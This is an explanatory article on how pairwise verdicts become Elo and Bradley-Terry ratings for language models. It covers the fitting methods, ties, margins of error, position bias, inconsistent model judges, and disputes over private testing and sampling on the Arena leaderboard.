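# Elo ratings for language-model outputs and the circularity of pairwise preference scores

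## How pairwise judgements become Elo ratings

An Elo rating expresses how strong a contestant is relative to its rivals, based on wins, losses and ties. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players, and researchers and companies now use the same scale to rank large language models. Two models answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer or calls a tie. A statistical calculation then turns many such verdicts into a rating for each model. A 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model.

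The judge can be a person, but now it is often another language model (a "model judge"), which costs less and returns a verdict in seconds. The ratings can be partly circular in three ways. A rating depends on the opponents in the pool, which is the set of contestants whose results are used in one calculation. A model judge may favour answers that resemble its own. A developer can also train a system on verdicts that the system itself produced, so the judgements behind the ratings can shape the system being rated.

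### Why judges compare answers in pairs

Many tests of language models, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, have an answer key, so a program can check each reply and report the percentage correct. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such key. For example, one prompt reproduced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December progress report from LMSYS, the research group behind the best-known ranking site, is a request for a short scene from a novel in which a wicked lamia coils around an adventurer. Thousands of different replies could be good. The site, now called Arena, said it went beyond older benchmarks because they mostly pose closed questions with short answers, and people use chat assistants differently.

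Judges use rating scales differently, so two judges who agree about a reply might give it a seven and a nine out of ten. Asking which of two replies is better removes the need for a shared scale, but it loses information about how good each reply is. A win over a terrible reply looks the same as a win over an excellent one until the calculation takes the opponent into account, and a judge who finds both replies useless can only record a tie.

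The number of pairs also grows quickly, because n language models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 427 models make 90,951. No site collects a large sample for every pair, so a statistical model has to estimate how two language models would fare against each other from their results against the others.

An Elo rating can apply to a model or to a single piece of text, and the two kinds of rating mean different things. When judges compare models, each comparison normally uses a new prompt and new answers, so a model's rating averages over the prompts used. A model that writes good code and poor verse gets one number, which depends on the mix of prompts. When judges compare single outputs, such as twenty drafts of the same abstract, the prompt and texts stay fixed and only the verdicts can vary. The resulting ratings rank the drafts, but they don't measure how the model that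 wrote them performs on other prompts, and they can't be meaningfully compared with ratings of answers to other prompts.

### From psychology to chess to chatbots

The method is about a century old. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of a thing varies from one occasion to the next, and that when comparing two things, the person prefers the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. We can then estimate how far apart two things lie on an underlying scale from how often people prefer one to the other. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo showed how to estimate the strengths of chess players from tournament results, even when some players had never met. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same probability model in 1952 as a tool for experiments with paired comparisons, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model.

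Elo's contribution was a practical method for chess federations, which needed ratings that an official could update by hand after each event using a printed table of expected scores and simple arithmetic. The United States Chess Federation adopted the system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970.

Amanda Askell and colleagues used Elo scores to compare language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). LMSYS brought Elo ratings to a wide public in the spring of 2023 through a website, Chatbot Arena. Its launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), included a first table covering 24 April to 1 May, led by Vicuna-13B, a small open model rated 1169. The design has changed little since. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor types any question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site names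 the models only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are shown do not count towards the ranking. LMSYS later spun the project out as a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

On 22 November 2026, the text ranking on Arena (2026) drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in its "High" setting, led with 1,527 points. An Arena table with margins of error from a few days earlier put it at 1,526 ± 10 on 4,273 votes, ahead of another Google model at 1,522 ± 5 on 20,779 votes. That four-point gap gives the leader an expected score of 50.6 percent and is smaller than either margin of error.

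Human voting is too slow for a developer who wants to compare two versions of a model the same day. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues proposed using a strong language model as the judge instead. The model received the question and both answers in one prompt, with instructions to name the better answer or declare a tie. The rating calculation uses only the list of verdicts, so it is the same whether a person or a model supplied them.

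### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose judges prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and model B to model C in 60 of 100. The odds are 3 to 2 in both cases. How often should we expect judges to prefer A to C?

Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply. Three to two, times three to two, makes nine to four, so A should win about 69.2 percent of the time. To make this work for a whole pool, the model gives each contestant a positive number, its worth w, and sets the odds of A against B equal to w_A divided by w_B. Turned into a probability, that is

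P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

The multiplication rule then holds for any chain of contestants, because (w_A / w_B) × (w_B / w_C) = w_A / w_C.

Sums are easier to handle than products, so statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the worth. Call it the strength, s = ln w. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_A gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The formula depends only on the difference between two strengths, so adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and some rankings set it by fixing one contestant's rating as an anchor. The formula also assumes that judges' preferences are transitive, which may not hold. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their verdicts.

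Thurstone assumed that impressions follow a normal distribution, and Elo at first assumed the same of chess players' performances. If the difference between two impressions instead follows a logistic distribution, which has nearly the same shape, the result is exactly Bradley and Terry's formula. In practice the choice makes little difference, and the logistic distribution is easier to compute with.

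### Fitting the strengths

Nobody observes a strength. The usual way to estimate the strengths is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the set of values under which the verdicts that actually came in would have been most probable. For the whole pool that probability, the likelihood, is a product over all pairs:

L = product over pairs i, j of P(i beats j)^(wins of i over j) × P(j beats i)^(wins of j over i)

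Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Setting the slope of that sum to zero for each contestant in turn leaves a condition that is easy to put into words. At the best-fitting strengths, the number of wins the model predicts for each contestant equals the number it really had:

wins of i = sum over opponents j of (comparisons between i and j) × P(i beats j)

A computer can start with equal strengths, raise those of contestants that won more than predicted, lower those of contestants that won less, and repeat until the strengths stop changing. Zermelo showed that only one set of strengths maximizes the likelihood of the observed results, up to a constant added to every strength.

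Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the same fit as a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each comparison is a row of data with a 1 in one contestant's column, a −1 in its opponent's and zeros elsewhere. The fitted coefficients are the contestants' strengths. An analyst can run the regression with existing software and add columns for anything else that might sway a verdict.

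The fit has no finite best estimate for a contestant that has won every comparison, because raising its strength always makes the data a little more probable. The same happens when one group of contestants has never lost to the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a penalty on large strengths, which keeps the estimates finite and unique. The problem is rare with thousands of human votes per model, but it is common when the contestants are single outputs. A model judge that runs without randomness gives the same verdict each time it compares the same two drafts, so one draft wins every repeat. If the judge's verdicts rank the drafts consistently from best to worst, the order is informative, but the distances between the ratings come entirely from the penalty that the analyst chose.

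### Conversion to Elo points

The Elo scale replaces the natural exponential with powers of ten and stretches the result so that 400 points stand for odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For the two formulas to agree, a strength difference of ln 10, about 2.303, has to become 400 points. Hence

R = (400 / ln 10) × s + constant ≈ 173.7 × s + constant

Angelopoulos and colleagues say that Arena converts strengths to ratings by multiplying by 400 and adding 1000. This reproduces the chess scale only if the strengths are already logarithms to base ten. If they were natural logarithms, the conversion would stretch every gap by a factor of 2.3, and a 400-point gap would mean odds of about 2.7 to 1. They note that the added constant is cosmetic.

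A lead of 100 points gives a model an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 200 points gives 76 percent. With a lead of only 10 points, a model should win about 51.4 percent of the time.

In the three-model example, A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beat C in 60 of 100. The odds in each case are 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.405, and multiplying by 173.7 gives a gap of 70.4 points. Together, the two gaps put A about 141 points above C, which corresponds to the 69.2 percent calculated above. Suppose the judges also compared A with C directly and preferred A in 69 of 100 comparisons. Taken alone, that result implies a gap of 139 points, so gaps of about 70, 70 and 141 points fit all three results almost perfectly.

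A joint fit has to settle the tiny disagreement that remains. A has 129 wins in 200 comparisons, B has 100 and C has 71. The numbers are symmetrical around B, so the gap from A to B must equal the gap from B to C. What is left is to find the gap d for which A's predicted wins come to 129:

100 × P(win with a lead of d) + 100 × P(win with a lead of 2d) = 129

Solving gives d = 69.8 points, so A and C are 139.7 points apart. If the average is set at 1000, A is rated 1070, B 1000 and C 930. Every result slightly affects every rating. For instance, the comparisons between A and C changed the estimated distance between A and B.

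### Elo's update, one result at a time

Elo's original procedure never looks at the whole record. It takes the current ratings, computes the expected score E_A from the formula above, and corrects A's rating after each game:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

S_A is A's actual score, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The K-factor scales the change. In chess, common values are 32 for newcomers and 16 for experienced players.

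If A leads B by 70.4 points and K = 32, A's expected score is 0.6, so A gains 12.8 points for a win and loses 19.2 for a loss. If A keeps winning six times in ten, gains and losses cancel on average, and its rating stays near its present value but never settles, because each new result moves it up or down. Each update is a small step that increases the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the latest comparison. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the sequential score's failure to converge as both its benefit and its drawback.

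Elo's sequential update suits chess because players improve and decline, so recent games better reflect their current form, and because a federation has to rate players who compete all over the world at different times. In December 2023, LMSYS explained why these reasons don't apply to language models. The site has a complete record of every comparison, so it doesn't need to update ratings piecemeal. A model with fixed weights also doesn't improve or decline, so the order of the votes contains no information about its strength, and a calculation that depends on that order picks up noise. LMSYS therefore replaced the sequential update with a single Bradley–Terry fit to all the data.

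In this example, A and B start with equal ratings and meet ten times, with A winning six and B winning four. The rows differ only in the order of those results, so they show how much noise the order can add to the ratings.

| Order of results | A's lead with K = 32 | A's lead with K = 4 | A's lead in a joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wins, then four losses | −6 | 7 | 70 |
| Four losses, then six wins | 90 | 9 | 70 |

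With the large K, the same ten results can put A behind B or 90 points ahead, depending on their order. The order hardly matters with the small K, but ten games barely move the ratings from their starting values. A joint fit to all ten results puts A 70 points ahead regardless of order.

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, studied the effect on a more realistic scale. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models with a known win probability, started both at 1400, and reshuffled the same outcomes up to 10,000 times. When the better model won at least 60 percent of comparisons, a single ordering was usually enough to rank the models correctly. When its true win rate was close to 50 percent, the rating curves kept crossing, and the final ranking depended on the shuffle. Larger values of K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles steadied the ratings.

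Averaging over many orderings did not always produce the correct ranking. In one of their three-model simulations, A beat B 75 percent of the time, B beat C 51 percent of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, the average over 100 shuffles wrongly put C (1361) above B (1343). B had lost many points to A, and with such small updates C's rating had not yet fallen far enough in response. With K = 16, B finished eight points above C. Human verdicts showed a similar pattern. The ratings of two Google models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-T5-XL, with win rates of 64 and 36 percent, hardly depended on the settings. The ratings of two Dolly models, with win rates of 51 and 49 percent, were unstable under a single ordering but steadied after 100 shuffles with a small K.

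Later work found shuffling less reliable. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared four rating methods on human judgements and advised against sequential Elo. They used 244,978 Arena comparisons among 57 models and a smaller, evenly balanced set of 2,858 comparisons among 11 models. On the smaller set, some models still changed places after more than 1,000 shuffles, and the ranking differed between K = 3 and K = 5. The best K in their tests was below the 32 that earlier language-model studies had borrowed from chess.

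Daynauth and colleagues also found that Elo forecast results on the Arena data better than Bradley–Terry did. They fitted each method to three quarters of the data and forecast the rest, scoring the forecasts by F1, a measure of overlap between predicted and actual wins that reaches 1 when they coincide. Elo scored 0.90 and Bradley–Terry 0.82 on the Arena data, but both scored 0.87 on the balanced data. The researchers attribute the difference to lopsided records such as that of GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, and whose strength the Bradley–Terry fit overestimated. This explanation is not fully satisfying, because a plain maximum-likelihood fit reproduces each contestant's total wins on the data it was fitted to. The error must therefore lie in how those wins were distributed over opponents, or in details such as the treatment of ties. Still, the result is a reason not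 to equate a stable rating with an accurate forecast. For large and uneven data sets, the researchers instead recommend Glicko, a descendant of Elo's system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

The case for a joint fit also depends on each model staying the same, and a company can change a model without renaming it. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them for the new calculation, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not immediately tell whether users preferred the older version or whether the voters, prompts and opponents had changed in the meantime. It has since tried to rate each dated version separately.

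### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, not ties. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, as chess does with draws. Other analysts drop the ties or extend the model with a parameter for how often they occur.

The treatment of ties affects the ratings. Suppose model A wins 48 of 100 comparisons with model B, loses 32 and ties 20. If ties count as half-wins, A scores 58 percent and leads by 56 Elo points. If ties are discarded, A has won 48 of 80, or 60 percent, and leads by 70. Counting ties as half-wins moves scores towards 50 percent and so reduces the gaps between ratings.

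Counting ties narrows the rating gaps considerably on the real leaderboard. Around 23 percent of the votes on Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 were ties. In the version of Arena's table that excludes ties, its rating rises from 1526 to 1550, and its lead over a Llama 3 model that Meta released in 2024 grows from 249 points to 356. Under the Elo formula, those leads mean expected scores of about 81 and 89 percent. The order at the top is the same in both versions, but a statement such as "250 points better" is incomplete without the rule for ties.

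### Margins of error

A rating alone doesn't show whether it came from 100 votes or 100,000. The usual way to show the difference in uncertainty is to bootstrap a confidence interval. Given 300 verdicts, for example, the bootstrap draws 300 at random with replacement, so some verdicts appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the strengths to this sample, and repeats both steps perhaps a thousand times. The range containing the middle 95 percent of a model's results is its 95 percent confidence interval.

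Before it changed methods, LMSYS estimated confidence intervals by shuffling the order of the votes and recomputing sequential Elo. Those intervals were too wide because they included variation caused by the vote order as well as uncertainty about the models. Bootstrapping the joint fit fixed this and barely changed the average ratings. More recently, LMArena replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives the intervals directly, which helped make its software more than 30 times faster.

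In the three-model example, the 100 comparisons between A and B alone put A ahead by 70 points, and the formula gives a margin of about ±70. Adding the 200 comparisons that involve C narrows the margin to about ±57, because they carry indirect information about A and B. A is probably better than B, but its lead could be 15 points or 125. Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving a margin takes four times as many votes. Narrowing it to four points, the gap between the two leaders on Arena, would take about 29,000 direct comparisons between two nearly equal models.

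Arena turns the intervals into what it calls a rank spread, the best and worst positions a model could hold. To find the worst position, the site counts the rivals whose upper limit is above the model's lower limit and adds one. In the November table, the lower limit of Gemini 4 Carbon was 1516. Two rivals had upper limits above that, at 1527 and 1517, so its spread ran from first to third.

All these intervals measure only the random variation in which verdicts were collected. They assume that the verdicts are independent and that the judge is sound. If every judge prefers long answers, collecting more votes narrows the interval around a rating that this preference has shifted.

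### Which answer comes first

A judge has to read one answer before the other, and an answer's position can affect the verdict, which is called position bias. Zheng and colleagues reported early on that model judges tended to favour the answer that came first in the prompt. Since March 2026 Arena has converted one in ten of its ordinary one-model chats into a comparison of two answers, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that human voters in these comparisons also leaned towards the answer on the left. Arena now corrects for this with an extra term in the Bradley–Terry fit.

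Position bias can produce a rating gap as large as one caused by a real difference in quality. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge chooses the first answer 60 percent of the time. If a script always puts A first, A wins 60 of 100 comparisons and appears 70 points stronger, the same lead it had in the example above when it was the better model. The error can't be detected from the verdicts alone.

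Assigning the positions at random removes the advantage on average. A stricter remedy, practical with a model judge, is to submit every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won both times and treated a split verdict as a tie. In the imaginary case, A now wins 60 times when it comes first and 40 times when it comes second, so the two models score equally.

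When the contestants differ in quality, swapping the order still leaves a small distortion. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, and the actual judge leans towards the first answer as strongly as before. A then wins about 69 percent of the comparisons in which it comes first and 50 percent of those in which it comes second. The average is 59.6 percent, which gives A a lead of 68 points instead of 70. The loss of information is a larger problem. Every comparison takes two calls to the judge, and if the judge follows the order, the result is a tie, whichever answer was better. If that happens often, the ratings bunch together, and an analyst who discards the ties keeps only the pairs on which the judge's preference was strong enough to survive the swap.

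## A rating describes a contestant only relative to its opponents

In a pairwise comparison, the judge compares two answers with each other. The ratings calculated from these verdicts therefore describe how far apart the models are, and they depend on which models were compared and how often. They can't measure how good a model is in absolute terms, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### Differences without a level

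Adding the same amount to every Bradley–Terry strength changes no predicted win rate, so the likelihood stays the same. Statisticians call this shift invariance. In the earlier three-model example, ratings of 1070, 1000 and 930 fit the verdicts exactly as well as 2070, 2000 and 1930. More votes can't settle which set is right, because the chance of each new vote also depends only on the difference between two models' ratings. A penalty on large strengths does select one overall level, but only because it pulls all the strengths towards zero.

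Suppose ten models each try to prove a theorem, and all ten proofs are wrong. A good judge can still prefer the proofs with smaller errors, and the ratings might run from 850 to 1150. Ten correct proofs that differ in clarity could produce the same ratings. In both cases the model rated 1150 is the best in its pool, but its rating doesn't show whether its proof is correct.

A model's rating can also fall although the model hasn't changed. Suppose the ranking keeps the pool's average at 1000, and a fourth model, rated 200 points above A, joins the three-model example. The average would rise to 1067.5, so the calculation subtracts 67.5 points from everyone, and A drops from 1070 to about 1003. Similarly, ratings that rise over time within one system don't necessarily show that the models improved, because the zero point may have moved.

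Two leaderboards have no common zero point, so a rating of 1200 on one may describe a weaker model than 1100 on the other. The same is true of one leaderboard at different times. Vicuna-13B led the first Chatbot Arena table with 1169 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026 with 1527. The difference of 358 points doesn't measure three and a half years of progress, because the two ratings come from different pools of models and different methods of calculation. A fair comparison requires rating both models in the same fit.

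Vicuna and Gemini don't have to meet directly. If Vicuna played models that played later models, and so on up to Gemini, the fit can add up the rating gaps along the chain. If the chain breaks, the pool splits into groups that never met, and the fit can shift one whole group up or down by any amount without changing any prediction within a group. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with seven models whose true ratings ran from 1000 to 1450. With 2,000 comparisons spread over all the pairs, the fit recovered the true order. When each model met only some of the others, the fit put four of the seven in the wrong places with the same number of comparisons.

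### What an anchor fixes

A ranking can set the zero point by giving one contestant, the anchor, a fixed rating such as 1000. Every other rating is then 1000 plus the estimated gap to the anchor. If B is the anchor in the example, A stays near 1070 when the strong fourth model joins, unless the new results change the estimated gap between A and B. GDPval-AA, a ranking of models on professional tasks, uses anchors to set its zero point.

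This works only as long as the anchor stays the same. If a company changes the model behind the anchor's name and its answers improve, every other model seems to get worse. The anchor's margin of error is zero by definition, so the uncertainty about its strength is added to the other models' margins. If few judges have compared the anchor with other models, all the other ratings become less certain, although the differences between them are no less certain than before.

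Rating gaps on two leaderboards may not be comparable even if both use the same anchor. Suppose a careful judge prefers A to B 75 percent of the time, which puts A 191 points ahead. A careless judge reads the answers only half of the time, preferring A at the same 75 percent rate, and otherwise flips a coin. A now wins 62.5 percent of the comparisons and leads by 89 points. The models are the same, and B can be anchored at 1000 on both leaderboards, but the gap is smaller because the second judge is less consistent. A 100-point lead on one leaderboard can therefore reflect a larger difference in quality than a 100-point lead on another.

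An anchor also doesn't set the judge's standard. A rating 100 points above the anchor means that the judge is expected to prefer the model's answer about 64 percent of the time. If most of the anchor's answers are wrong, most of the model's answers may be wrong too. If the judge prefers confident answers to correct ones, the anchored scale still ranks models by how confident their answers sound.

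### When one number per model is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant a single strength, which only works if preferences are transitive. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. Each contestant wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, so all three get the same rating. The fitted model then predicts a 50–50 split for every pair, although the actual split is 60–40. More votes would make this wrong prediction look more precise without correcting it.

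Preferences can form a cycle even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, a third of the prompts might ask for code, a third for verse and a third for translation. Suppose the true order of the models, from best to worst, is A, B, C on code, B, C, A on verse, and C, A, B on translation. A perfect judge then prefers A to B on code and translation, B to C on code and verse, and C to A on verse and translation, so each model beats one rival on two thirds of the prompts. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in 1785 for voters who each have a consistent ranking of three candidates. Separate ratings for code, verse and translation would remove the cycle in this case, because a single rating averages over three different orders.

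To save money, many tests compare each model with one fixed opponent, called a baseline. In the 60-percent cycle, the choice of baseline determines the ranking. The table gives each model's win rate against the baseline, with a model's win rate against itself set at 50 percent.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
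| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

A round robin, in which every model meets every other equally often, avoids choosing a baseline, but the ratings still depend on which models enter. If an exact copy of C joins the pool, the two copies each win half of their comparisons with each other, and each does as well against A and B as C did before. B now has 160 wins in 300 comparisons, the two copies of C have 150 each, and A has 140. The joint fit puts B about 17 points above the copies and A about 17 points below them, so B leads A by about 35 points even though judges still prefer A to B 60 percent of the time. As the number of copies grows, B's lead over A approaches 141 points.

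Comparing the original C twice as often with A and B produces the same rating gaps as adding the copy. When preferences form cycles, a site that shows some models more often than others changes the ratings in the same way as a company that submits near-copies. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which rules out cycles, extra copies and extra comparisons would only narrow the margins of error. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real verdicts depart from the formula.

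### How often model judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the assumption on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares every contestant's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. They used either GPT-4-Turbo or the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers from 20 models. They ran each pair of answers through the judge twice in each order, then averaged the four probabilities the judge assigned to each answer. They counted an average between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie.

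They then examined groups of three models and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts were inconsistent with one another. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, this happened on 4 percent of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 percent when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21 to 23 percent of prompts regardless of which models were compared.

Those figures include much milder inconsistencies than a full cycle, such as A beating B while C ties with both. Without the rule for ties, the rates fall to 0.25–2.9 percent for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three coin flips would form a cycle 25 percent of the time, so both judges were far from random. The low rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't make it a good judge, however, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would never produce a cycle. The researchers suspect that after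 they averaged out the effect of order, other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, decided its verdicts.

Most of the inconsistency occurred alongside position bias. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closely matched models, its verdicts were inconsistent on 68 of 805 prompts, and on 67 of those, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its preferences. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause because a few inconsistent cases occur without it, but this comparison had only one such case.

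Changing the judge's instructions helped little. A checklist of questions reduced the number of inconsistent prompts from 68 to 64. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before its verdict made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of inconsistent prompts to 153. Because these gains were limited, *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing inconsistent preferences from the data used to train judges.

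For a leaderboard, cycles between whole models matter more than cycles on single prompts. Xu and colleagues found none among the 20 models when they averaged over both orders. When they used one random order and a single call to the judge, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen. Even with averaging, the win rates deviated slightly from what Elo ratings predict. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same. It won 72 percent of the time, which gives it a lead of 164 Elo points over Claude instead of the expected 131.

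Such differences are enough to change a ranking that uses a fixed baseline. GPT-4-Turbo ranked above GPT-4o when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus, with win rates of 72 and 68 percent, but below it when the baseline was Llama 3 70B, with win rates of 67 and 68 percent. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20 percent of the models kept the same position throughout. On average, two rankings placed 61 percent of the models in the same positions. Not all of this movement is evidence of non-transitive preferences. With 805 prompts, a one-point difference in win rate is well within chance, and closely matched models would sometimes change places even if the judge's preferences were transitive.

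Xu and colleagues recommend a full round robin followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. The resulting ranking agreed slightly better than AlpacaEval's with human votes on Chatbot Arena. When both corrected for answer length, its Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 96.4 percent, against 95.0 percent for AlpacaEval's, where 100 percent means an identical order. Without that correction, the figures were 85.4 and 81.4 percent, so correcting for length helped more than adding opponents. A full round robin also requires comparing each new model with every model already ranked. The researchers' alternative uses fewer comparisons by choosing opponents close to the new model's estimated strength. It needs about five opponents for a leaderboard of 20 models and gives nearly the same result.

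The round robin averages over the opponents but doesn't remove cycles. In the final version of the paper, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single score assumes transitive preferences, but consider it sufficient for ranking because cycles between models were so rare. That seems reasonable for a broad ranking of these 20 models, but it is less reassuring for closely matched models, where inconsistency was most common and a few points decide which one ranks first.

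### Repeated prompts and a game-theoretic remedy

The mix of prompts can shift ratings just as the mix of opponents can. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare answers from 17 models, including its own, to 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. It judged each pair of answers eight times, four in each order. Gemini came first in the Elo ranking. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini had done badly. After 250 additions, it had dropped well down the ranking, although no model had written a new answer.

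A separate simulation tested how this affects developers who aim for the top rating. At each step, a developer added whichever new model would rank first. Under Elo, successive models specialised in the skill most common in the prompts, because improving that skill raised the average fastest. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models made the specialisation worse.

Their remedy treats the evaluation as a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and two others, called the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. When the judge prefers the answer from the king's model, the king gains up to one point and the rebel loses the same amount. The rebel loses a full point if it picks the same model as the king, which discourages copying. The prompt player gains when the verdict is clear, whichever side wins, so it looks for prompts that separate the models.

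Players can mix their choices at random. The method looks for an equilibrium, a set of mixtures where no player would gain by changing only its own. A model's rating is how much the king's expected result would change if the king switched from its equilibrium mixture to that model. No rating can be above zero, because the king would then gain by switching.

Copies matter less in a game because they add no new options. In rock-paper-scissors, a second identical rock doesn't let a player do anything new, and Liu and colleagues show that all the ratings stay at zero when they duplicate rock. The 60-percent cycle has the same structure, so A, B and C would still have equal ratings no matter how many copies of C entered.

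A game can have many equilibria with different ratings. Liu and colleagues found 128 mixed equilibria in their data and needed a rule for choosing among them. A common approach starts from an even mixture of all the options, which gives B 90 percent of the weight if there are nine copies of B and one of A. They devised a measure of evenness that treats identical options as one, so A and B start with half each. Under this rule, Gemini stayed in first place even after 500 hostile copies were added. With the standard measure, the ratings still changed as copies were added. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but in a test with up to 1,000 slightly altered ones, the rankings changed gradually, while Gemini's Elo position kept falling.

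Whether repeated prompts should count depends partly on what the ranking is for. If a thousand people ask for help with the same kind of spreadsheet, a ranking for those people should give weight to the repetition because it shows what they need, but it shouldn't reward a company for sending the same prompt a thousand times to hurt a rival. The equilibrium method can't tell these cases apart and discounts both. It also gives most of its weight to a small number of prompts that separate the strongest models, so its ratings may be a poor guide to everyday use. Elo averages over all the prompts it receives, so its ratings are a good summary only if those prompts are a good sample. The equilibrium method also needs a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt, while a Bradley–Terry fit can work with a sparse sample.

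### Who enters the pool, and how often

On a public leaderboard, companies decide which models to submit and the operator decides how often to show them. Singh and colleagues examined both kinds of decision on Chatbot Arena, using about two million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and was unhappy with how rarely they appeared.

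*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The count is approximate because they identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one version public, in second place. That entry also caused a dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference, and they added the publicly released model to the board.

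Choosing the highest-rated of several versions exaggerates a model's strength even if the versions are identical, because each rating includes some luck. If 27 equally good versions each have a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

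Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that submits both models can still publish whichever score came out higher by chance.

The dispute over the size of the effect is more substantial. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Simple sampling theory gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring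 of 50 equally good versions would be rated about 14 points too high.

The larger figures also reflect real differences between versions, and where these exist, private testing helps a company find the better version, so its higher score is partly deserved. Arena considers this a benefit of the service. Private testing can still be unfair to a company that entered only one version, and the chosen version may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters. But an 11-point boost from luck alone is enough to matter at the top of the table, where the first two models were four points apart in November 2026.

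New votes collected after release remove the part of a score's exaggeration that is due to luck. If the site pools 3,000 private votes with 3,000 new ones, half of that part remains, and if it discards the private votes, none does. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, the score of any model tested before its release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately, so the public can't see how many attempts preceded a published score. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result.

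Arena also showed some models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of all comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent. Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. Singh and colleagues put the share of open models at 8.8 percent and Arena put it at 40.9 percent, mostly because Singh and colleagues counted only fully open-source models. Their estimate rises to 38.6 percent when it includes models whose weights are public, such as Llama.

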